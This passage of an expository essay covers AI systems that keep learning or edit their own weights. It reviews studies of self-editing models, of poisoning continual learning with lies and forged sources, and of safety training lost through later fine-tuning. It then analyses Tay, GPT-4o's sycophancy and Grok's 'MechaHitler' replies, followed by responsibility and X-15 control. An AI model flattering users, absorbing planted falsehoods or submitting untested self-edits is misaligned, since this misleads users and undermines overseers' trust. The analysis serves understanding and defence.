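| The goal, with advice to study unfinished answers first and keep only edits that tests supported | An explanation of what was going wrong |
| 3,000 practice problems with correct answers | Which problems to use in its tests |
| The model's results on 256 of the problems, including how many answers ran out of space | Which answers and layers to examine |
| Software for reading and replacing weights, with a ready-made function for one kind of edit | Which weights to change, and by how much |
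| Up to 20 runs of the edited or unedited model and 200 runs of code | How to spend those runs |
| In later sessions, a final check on reserved problems | Whether to submit the edit or withdraw it |

The initial results nearly revealed the fault. In one session, 80.5 per cent of answers hit the 4,096-token limit, while almost every answer that finished was correct. The model's diagnosis was that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop at the right point.

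It then looked for the cause in its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It averaged these numbers over answers that finished and over answers that ran out of tokens, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, u. Its edits weakened this direction in the matrices W through which a layer writes its output:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

If a layer's output is (3, 4), u points along the first axis and α is 0.05, the output becomes (2.85, 4).

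The model first edited layers 56 and 48, near the end of the network, where the two kinds of answer differed most. In most of its tests, these edits did harm. It then tried layer 8, using 20 answers of each kind and an α of 0.05. This edit helped in three tests in a row, so the model submitted it. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

Gains were larger after Fan and colleagues changed the procedure. The model could now compare up to four edits at once. After it chose one, the software tested that edit on problems the model had not been able to use, and the model then made its final decision. Of the first eight sessions under these rules, five ended without an edit. The edits from the other three changed accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

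The edit that gained 6.6 points simply added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's explanation, this makes older material fade from the summary faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

After the edit, the share of the model's answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. Of the answers it finished, about 86 per cent were right both before and after. The edit taught the model no new mathematics, but it was still useful because an unfinished answer is worthless to a user.

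The abstract also claims that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, with each edit better than the last. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated gains would be in ascending order by chance one time in six. The average gain over all eight sessions was 1.4 points.

### How far the controls go

The measurement looks careful. Fan and colleagues chose the problems and the statistical test in advance, and had each version of the model answer every problem eight times with matching random seeds. The 95 per cent interval for the 6.6-point gain runs from 5.0 to 8.1. Their software blocked gradients and optimisers. It also rejected edits that only multiplied a whole matrix by one number, because such edits could act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words.

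The paper doesn't report a comparison with a plain search, such as a short script that tries adding 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and so on to the same settings, with the same number of tests. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the model's reasoning contributed. The tests also used only mathematics problems, so the edits' effects on other abilities and on safety are unknown.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a fault they had planted. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with very strong random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 new problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, told only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in every other matrix it checked. The model capped the extreme values in the damaged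 matrix and 19 others, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original.

The model had found the damaged matrix, but its other 19 changes did harm. Capping that matrix alone would have brought the copy to 55.0 per cent. The fault was also easy to spot, because the experimenters had to use strong noise. Noise less than a third as strong hardly affected the model's accuracy.

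Smaller models from the same family did much worse:

- The 2-billion model made no edit. Nine in ten of its pieces of code failed, and at one point it wrote that it had no actual weights to change.
- The 4-billion model tested 17 edits, and in every test the edited version solved nothing. It kept adding changes, up to 240 groups of weights, and withdrew them all at the end.
- The 9-billion model added random noise to some of its weights, tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, and submitted the edit anyway. Its accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

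Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability "emerges with scale". This is plausible, since a model that can't write working code can't do the task. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which made tests slow. When the 27-billion-parameter model worked on its own weights with that limit, it withdrew its edit too. All the edits that improved its own weights came from sessions with a shorter limit, which the smaller models never had. The repair task is better evidence for an effect of scale. All four models attempted it with the longer limit, each on a damaged copy of itself, and only the 27-billion-parameter model got its copy to solve any of the new problems, though each model had just one try.

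The model that made the edits was also frozen throughout each session, and its edits applied to a copy that it could run. Ashby would have recognised this as one machine changing another. Such edits have one advantage over training, which is that anyone can read "add 0.5 to these 48 settings" and reverse it, although reading it does not reveal what else it will change.

### Learning false claims

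A model that keeps learning from its users needs some way to decide which claims to learn. Several recent methods select text with high surprise, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of France and "Rome" a probability of 0.001, their surprise values are 0.1 and 6.9. A method that learns anything above 1 will therefore learn the false claim that the capital is Rome and skip the correct answer.

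Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested this on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They fed each model a stream of short claims: truths and lies about invented people, and lies about real things that the model already knew. In the main tests, which used the smallest model, learning by surprise absorbed 99 to 100 per cent of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86 per cent of those about invented people.

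Picking claims for surprise added to the harm, but most of it came from training on unchecked claims at all. Training the model on the same number of claims picked at random still led it to absorb 88.9 per cent of the lies about known facts, compared with 99.5 per cent in the same test when the claims were picked for surprise.

The obvious remedy is a judge, a second model that must approve each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1 per cent of the lies, but it also rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly those without a source. Another judge, phi4, accepted only 30 per cent of genuine updates to well-known facts, even when given a source and told it was correct. A model with such a judge is fairly safe from lies but will be slow to learn when facts change.

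Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore added an evidence check. The system learns a claim that contradicts what the original model had learned only if a trusted source states the same thing, and it then doesn't need the judge's approval. They tested this with sources for half the claims and a simulated judge that was right 90 per cent of the time. Of every 1,000 claims the model learned, 24 were lies, compared with 44 with the judge alone.

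The remedy works only if the sources are reliable. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts, the figure rose to 65 per 1,000, worse than the 41 for the judge alone in the same test. The evidence check can't distinguish forged sources from real ones, so anyone who can edit the sources can teach the model false claims.

Ordinary before-and-after tests did not help either. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried undoing any update that damaged the model's answers about unrelated facts. When the judge was right 70 per cent of the time, lies made up 15.3 per cent of what the model learned without this test and 14.7 per cent with it. A lie about one fact hardly changes the model's answers about others. A company that checks each new checkpoint against a fixed set of questions could miss false beliefs for the same reason.

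### Losing safety training

Training on harmless material can also weaken a chatbot's safety training. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but this behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so later training can overwrite it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues treated this loss as ordinary catastrophic forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and tried the standard remedies for it.

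They first trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 examples of how to handle harmful and harmless requests. Then they trained it on a new task and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. One remedy was a form of rehearsal called dark experience replay. It stores some of the old safety prompts along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the new training, it minimises

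error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

where λ sets how strongly the model has to keep its old responses. For the maths task, 250 stored examples were enough to make a large difference.

| Later training | Complied with harmful requests, ordinary training | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Judging film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Writing code | 46.4% | 0.5% |
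| Maths problems, with 10% harmful examples mixed in | 76.7% | 2.3% |

The first row is alarming because few people would expect school maths to teach a model to help with harmful requests. It shows that this can happen even when the motive is innocent and the data is clean.

Rehearsal lowered the model's score on the new maths task to 22.0 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent after ordinary training. In the runs with harmful examples mixed into the maths, the model with rehearsal refused 14.4 per cent of requests that only looked dangerous, up from 1.3 per cent. When harmful examples made up 30 per cent of the training data, it still complied with 4.8 per cent of harmful requests.

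Rehearsal can protect only what the stored examples represent, and it works only if someone has kept them. People who download an open model usually don't have its original safety data. Methods that need no old examples were less dependable. With one that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, the model still complied with 44.8 per cent of harmful requests after the maths training. The models in these tests are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

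### Limits on how far the weights can move

Rehearsal makes forgetting less likely but does not rule it out. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds without knowing the next update in advance. They calculate a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a given requirement. If an update takes the weights outside that region, they move the weights back inside.

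In the example with one weight, suppose the squared error on task A must not exceed 0.25, which allows any w from 0.5 to 1.5. Training on B pulls w from 1 towards 0, but the method stops it at 0.5. The squared error on B falls from 4 to 1, and the error on A stays within its limit whatever data or update rule changes w.

Nobody can calculate the region exactly for a real network, so the method gives each weight a range, passes these ranges through the network and works out the worst result they could produce. The estimate is always safe, but it gets more pessimistic with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network may be almost frozen. The experiments used fairly small image classifiers and text classifiers built on language models, which differ greatly from a chatbot that updates all its weights.

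The guarantee also covers only a property that somebody can measure, on data like the test data. Even then it is a statement of probability. By the paper's formula, developers with 1,000 test examples who accept a 5 per cent chance of being wrong need a margin of

√(ln 20 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.039

Promising an error rate of at most 10 per cent therefore requires showing a worst case of about 6.1 per cent on the examples. This method could be used to check that a model still recognises hate speech as accurately as before, but not that it still behaves safely, because nobody can write safe behaviour down as a single score.

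Liu and colleagues have the more modest goal of letting a model learn while its released file stays exactly the same. Many released models store each weight as one of only 16 values to save memory. If the nearest stored values to a weight are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, any number between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. Their method, in-cell learning, moves the weight the model uses within that interval, for example to 0.13. Rounding gives back 0.1, so the original file is always recoverable. The update is stored in a separate file, and operators can remove it by subtraction.

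On published models, the method used these small movements to store 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts. But the intervals fill up as the model learns more. In a series of six tasks on a model with 8 billion weights, the score on a newly learned task fell from 0.761 at the start of the series to 0.376 at the end. To make more room, the operators have to round the updated weights to new stored values, which creates a new released file.

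Forgetting also remained a problem. In one series, the model kept only 19.3 per cent of its first task after five later updates. Rehearsal raised this to 84.8 per cent.

People can easily assume that a running model is unchanged because its released file is unchanged. But when billions of weights shift, for example from 0.1 to 0.13, the running model computes a different function. Over one series of updates, its score on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell by 13.7 points. Liu and colleagues state that test results for the released file do not carry over to the updated model. Their method gives operators an exact version to go back to and a separate record of each change, but operators still have to test the model that people are using.

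### Is learning in use the main thing missing?

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that a central problem with current AI systems is that they stop learning once they are in use. People do much of the learning for them by choosing the data and the training methods. Animals learn by both watching and acting, and switch between the two as needed. The researchers propose building systems with both kinds of learning and a controller that switches between them.

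The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view after trying to use language models in his own work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that employees become valuable over months, as they pick up context and learn from their mistakes, and that nobody can coach a model in this way. He compared the attempt to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After each failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, but no student learns to play just by reading them.

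Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He thought broad training and what a model can learn from a long context might be enough for most of the economic value, even if models never learned on the job as people do. He also expected researchers to make good progress on learning on the job within a year or two. A context of a million tokens holds about 50 hours of reading at the speed used earlier for agents' notes, more than a new employee reads in the first week.

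Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's view of how much a frozen model can do. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, putting transcripts in the prompt helped the agent far more than either rule for changing its weights. Notes are also less hazardous, because bad ones are easier to remove than bad weight changes.

His forecast about progress is harder to judge. Researchers can now write thousands of facts into a released model, but that model got worse at learning with each update. One model has found an edit to its own weights that gained 6.6 points, but the edit mainly helped it finish its answers. Neither comes close to the assistant Patel described, which gets much better at a particular job by doing it for six months.

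The disagreement therefore depends on how much of a job people can put into words. Notes should be enough where experience consists of facts and procedures, such as which tool to use or which file to check. Patel's saxophone is an example of a skill that written instructions don't convey, and if many office jobs depend on such skills, longer contexts will not replace changes to the weights. Testing this would require following the same model through months of one job, with and without weight updates. The longest series in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison had 44 tasks.

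## Three chatbot failures: what was learned and what was written

Metales and Grabenheinrich fed lies to small language models to see which ones the models would absorb. Twitter users did something similar to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist abuse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after it praised Hitler. All three companies published explanations, but they differed on how much of the problem came from learning and how much from something a person had written.

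### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft designed Tay to chat like a young American and to learn from the people it talked to. Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quoted Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay began posting offensive messages within hours of its launch, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

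Some of those posts required no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) explains that if a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. A programmer could write such a function in a few lines, and it would work the same way on the bot's first day as on its last. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

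The repeat function produced some of Tay's abusive posts, but probably not all of them. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts itself. A generated post could have drawn on text from before the launch, on the message Tay was answering, or on something it had stored from earlier chats. Only the last would mean that users had taught it something lasting. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) describes Tay as using people's replies to refine its conversational model, but doesn't give the update rule. There also seems to be no public count of repeated and generated posts, so any percentage for either would be a guess.

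The two causes may also have interacted. If Tay learned from its own conversations, a slur that a user made it repeat could have influenced its later replies.

While Tay was running, an outsider could have tested it for lasting changes by sending it the same harmless questions from new accounts every hour. The repeat function would not have changed the answers, but learning from abusive users might have. After Microsoft took Tay down, only the company could run such a test.

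Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* compares Tay with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft bot in China that some reports called kinder. The comparison does not show that users caused the difference, because the bots worked in different languages and on different social networks, and Microsoft may have built them differently. A controlled test would train two identical neural networks on different data.

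Microsoft's engineers then stopped Tay making racist and sexist remarks, according to the News-Letter, but blocking the kinds of remark that have already caused trouble does little to prevent other kinds. On 30 March they accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that it posted about drugs before a second shutdown.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

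*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new GPT-4o complimented users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

For each update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good replies, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its replies. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and people decide how much each signal counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

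Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
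|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once user ratings make up more than about 43 per cent of the weight. If two changes each moved a quarter of the weight towards what users like, the frank reply would still score higher after either one alone, but both together would train the model to flatter. Nobody would have written an instruction to flatter, just as nobody at Cursor told Composer to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

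The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because it had scored well, despite the testers' unease.

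The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and a model trained partly to get high ratings will tend to do well on that measure.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus took about three days to detect the problem and less than two more to fix it. This was quick, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

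Users could see the flattery, but they could not check OpenAI's explanation for it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first statement "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. Even the longer one omits the weights on the reward signals and the results of the user trial. To confirm the cause, an outsider would need the old and new checkpoints and, ideally, a third one trained without the ratings. OpenAI claimed only that each change "may have played a part".

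### Grok and eleven stray instructions

The chatbot Grok replies publicly when users of X tag @grok in a post. It reads a set of written instructions and the thread it is replying to. In July 2025 it began producing antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of its Nazi references were unprompted.

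xAI blamed a code change. xAI's *Groks instructies* (2025), a copy of the company's statement under a Dutch title, gives the sequence. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software outside the language model caused eleven outdated instructions to be added to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched @grok off at about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the change.

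xAI then looked for the lines responsible using *ablations*, removing parts of the system and running it again to see what changed, and named three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to match it. xAI deleted the whole set, replayed the kinds of thread that had caused trouble, and said it would publish the new prompt.

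Outsiders could check some of this because xAI already kept a public record of Grok's instructions. *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* (2025) pointed readers to the lines that the company had added and later removed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But that instruction was not among the eleven lines, which had entered the prompt by another route and which outsiders learned of only when xAI published them. The company did not release the results of its ablations.

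The blogger thezvi wrote *No, Grok, No* before xAI's explanation came out, and he discussed the published line. He was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he suspected that xAI had also been retraining the model. He also noted that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally, which fits xAI's account of a fault outside the model. Screenshots were poor evidence either way, because a message to Grok could contain invisible instructions.

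Musk also pointed to the training, writing on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok between two political extremes through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. His explanation seems to conflict with a statement that stressed the fault was independent of the language model, but both can be true. The added lines may have set off the behaviour, and a model trained on different text might have responded to them differently. That would be an interaction of the kind Lewontin described.

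The name came back within days in Grok 4, xAI's next model. According to the company's explanation, quoted in another post by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the joke about "MechaHitler" in the publicity about the earlier failure.

### How the cause decides the repair

A reader who saw only the offensive word could not tell whether it came from an instruction, a search result or the model's weights. To find out, somebody has to change one of these and leave the rest alone:

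| Where the cause is | How to test for it | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function in the code | Send the same text without the trigger phrase | Remove the function | Tay's repeated posts |
| Instructions in the prompt | Run the same thread without those lines | Delete the lines | Grok on 8 July, by xAI's account |
| Text that the system reads in use | Change the search results or the thread | Block the source, or change when the system searches | Grok 4's surname |
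| Weights | Give the same prompts to an earlier checkpoint | Return to that checkpoint, or retrain | GPT-4o's flattery |

The wrong repair can leave the fault in place. If xAI had gone back to an earlier Grok model but kept the faulty code, the code would have added the same eleven lines to the older model's prompt. OpenAI could not have fixed the flattery by deleting an instruction from its system prompt, because the flattery came from training. Removing Tay's repeat function would have stopped the repeated posts at once but left anything the bot had learned from users.

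A written repair can still help with a learned fault. OpenAI's change to the system prompt removed much of the harm while the company prepared a full return to the old version. But the altered weights remained, so their effects could reappear in conversations where the new instructions had less influence. Musk spent hours working on Grok's prompt, which suggests how frustrating it can be to correct learned behaviour this way.

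### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) asked who should answer for a machine that changes its own behaviour. He started from the common view that blame requires control, meaning that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise.

With ordinary machines, we can tell from the instructions for use who had control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down her house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

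Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The building's owner didn't tell the lifts to do this. The manufacturer wrote a sound program, but the lifts have since changed its settings. The wait may not even be a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. So it would be unjust to blame the owner or the manufacturer, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. He didn't think society could close it by giving up learning machines, because many tasks are too complicated for fixed programs.

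Matthias's argument is strongest where learning continues after release, so it applies best to Tay. Microsoft could not have predicted any particular post that Tay generated. But the repeat function was ordinary code, for which Matthias would hold the maker responsible. For the learned posts, Microsoft only needed to expect that some Twitter users would feed the bot abuse, and Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse. The users who did this acted deliberately, so they had the control that blame requires. Tay was also not a necessity, as lifts are in a ninety-floor tower.

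GPT-4o fits the argument badly. Its weights didn't change while people used it, so OpenAI could test the version it was about to release. Its own testers had also warned the company, which could have kept an older version in service. OpenAI controlled the launch, even though it could not foresee each flattering reply.

If xAI's account is right, Grok's failure on 8 July hardly involves the gap between what was written and what was learned. People changed some code, the change had a bad effect, and other people found the lines and deleted them. If the training text mattered more than the company acknowledged, we would have to ask who chose that text.

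Matthias partly anticipated this kind of answer. In a footnote, he accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly describing their dangers, but added that there might be no safer system to sell. He also deliberately treated moral blame and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A society can require the lift company to compensate the executive without deciding that anybody there behaved badly. The gap remains where the makers tested carefully, warned their customers and still met a failure that nobody could reasonably have expected, and none of these three episodes is a clear example of that.

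### Is modern AI grown?

Matthias wrote that programmers were turning from coders into creators of "software organisms". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a similar image in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to its second chapter, contrasts modern AI with traditional handcrafted software. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares explained that people write and roughly understand the process that shapes a model, but don't understand the resulting model. When it misbehaves, he said, they can't find the line of code responsible and change "true" to "false".

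The book builds a much larger argument on this. It claims that training gives AI systems drives nobody intended, which may do little harm while the systems are weak. It argues that a system far more capable than people would follow such drives at our expense, and we would die as a side effect.

Soares used both GPT-4o and Grok as examples. The narrow claim fits GPT-4o well, since its flattery came from training and OpenAI had no single line to correct. He said that all OpenAI could do was ask the model nicely to stop, and that this largely didn't work. He left out that OpenAI also went back to the earlier version, which worked. This doesn't refute him, because restoring an old checkpoint doesn't require understanding the new one.

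On Grok, he said that Musk had tried to retrain it to be less "woke" and that it then declared itself MechaHitler. That conflicts with xAI's account, in which engineers found lines of instructions to delete. But none of the three lines they blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, and Grok's response to them depended on what it had already learned. So even in xAI's account, people wrote instructions for a model whose reaction they couldn't predict. By contrast, people deliberately built Tay's repeat function.

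The image also makes networks sound more mysterious than they are. For example, McGrath and colleagues could identify many chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero, though this is far from predicting everything a network will do.

Most criticism of the book concerns its larger argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were defending their own work in AI, object that the book relies on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book doesn't fully explain. The chatbot episodes give these critics some support. Soares treats strange failures as evidence of unintended drives, but a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's flattery is that the reward favoured it. He acknowledges that such cases are blurry, because a thumbs-up in the training data doesn't show whether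 the user was helped or merely flattered. The companies also noticed all three failures within days and could withdraw the systems, so we can learn little from these episodes about a system that people couldn't withdraw.

### The people who chose the data, the objective and the release

Saying that AI is grown doesn't imply that nobody is in charge of it. *We don't craft AI, we grow it* (Bhattacharya, 2025) concludes from the growth image that responsibility "becomes diffuse". But people grow guard dogs too, and someone who trains one to attack and lets it loose in a park can't excuse himself by saying that he never designed its brain.

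The usual reply to Matthias is that people chose what the system learned from, what counted as success, and when to release it. Samuel gave Wiener a similar answer in 1960. Microsoft let strangers supply the data for Tay, a public bot. OpenAI added user ratings to the objective and released the resulting model despite its testers' doubts. xAI released a code change without noticing what it added to the prompt. Lee took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for failing to foresee the attack on Tay, and OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was ultimately its job.

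This reply is right about all three episodes, but it establishes less than it may seem to, because makers can choose a reward without knowing what it will produce. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort. OpenAI deserves more blame for launching after its testers' warnings than for adding the ratings, because the warnings had given it a reason to hesitate.

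The reply also works well here because a single company trained, released and ran each chatbot. Composer 2 is a harder case because Moonshot AI, Cursor and the programmers who used it all made choices that shaped the result. Knowing that people made those choices doesn't settle which of them should be held responsible for a fault. A regulator can settle this by rule, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by holding the designer accountable.

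## Learning systems in aircraft and medical devices: what regulators accept

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model after people had used it for a few days, but an aircraft's controls have to work within seconds, so aviation regulators want evidence of safety before passengers fly. That evidence is harder to produce if the system changes itself in flight. Even so, pilots were flying with such a system by December 1961, in the X-15 rocket plane.

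### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 dropped from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, fired its rocket and could climb above 350,000 feet before gliding back. Near the top there was almost no air, so moving the tail surfaces had hardly any effect, but the effect grew as the aircraft descended.

A controller's *gain* determines how strongly it reacts. In the X-15, it was the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. A gain high enough for thin air would be much too high in the denser air lower down.

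Suppose that the controller works in steps, and that each correction equals the error times the gain times the effectiveness of the tail. With an effectiveness of 1, an initial error of 8 changes like this:

| Gain | Error after one step | Error after two steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | The error dies out smoothly |
| 1.9 | −7.2 | 6.5 | The aircraft swings back and forth, and the swings slowly shrink |
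| 2.5 | −12 | 18 | The swings grow |

The critical gain here is 2, and the controller makes things worse at any gain above that. If the tail becomes four times as effective during the descent, the critical gain falls to 0.5.

The first two X-15s let the pilot select the gain, while the third had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted it automatically. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep this oscillation below a preset size. Designers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

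People had specified the desired response, the permitted oscillation, the range of gains and the rule for changing them. The controller acquired its three gains, one for each axis of rotation, entirely in flight. It could raise or lower a gain as needed, unlike Ashby's homeostat, which stepped through its settings without any guide to which would work.

The MH-96 flew 65 times. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the conventional system, but they preferred it in thin air, where its higher gain damped the aircraft's swings earlier in the descent. It also compensated for changes to the aircraft. Technicians once coated one tail surface with about half an inch of experimental material, and the handling stayed the same.

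The system's weakness was that it adjusted the gain using only the oscillation it measured. Slack in the control linkages hid small movements, so the gain could stay too high as the aircraft descended. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could push the gain too low. On two flights, large commands overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose above its critical value and the pilot briefly lost control of roll. The rule for changing the gain was working as designed, but the measured oscillation no longer showed how close the aircraft was to instability.

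### The crash of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to carry out a series of experiments. One minute after launch, the motor of a probe on the right wingtip began to arc, which sent electrical noise through the aircraft. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown on the X-15 before, but only at lower altitudes, and nobody had tested whether its off-the-shelf motor was safe in thinner air.

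The noise impaired the controls and the instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to turn away from its direction of travel. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he later seems to have read it as if it were in normal mode. Ground controllers had no display of his heading and told him he was in "real good shape". At 230,000 feet, the aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

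Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts the start of the oscillation seven seconds after the spin ended. The control surfaces swung to the limits of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

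The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft go off course because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo, and that the adaptive controller had then caused the break-up. The board's two main recommendations were a heading display for ground controllers and medical tests for pilots' susceptibility to vertigo, neither of which concerned the adaptive controller.

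NASA reopened the case decades later. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues, who worked on the same review, put less blame on Adams. They argue that the arcing started the accident, that managers should have required tests of the probe, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the warnings appeared. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

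They agree with the board that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control, and the evidence indicates he forgot. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have occurred.

The adaptive controller therefore turned a dive that Adams might have survived into a break-up, though it did not start the accident. The crash shows that a system can adapt well on dozens of flights and still fail when several faults coincide. A fixed-gain controller might not have been safer on every flight, since the MH-96 had advantages in this same part of the descent.

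Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation. His team found the conditions for it with *describing function analysis*, an early twentieth-century method for predicting when certain control systems will oscillate. A mathematical analysis can cover a whole range of conditions at once, rather than only the cases somebody chooses to simulate.

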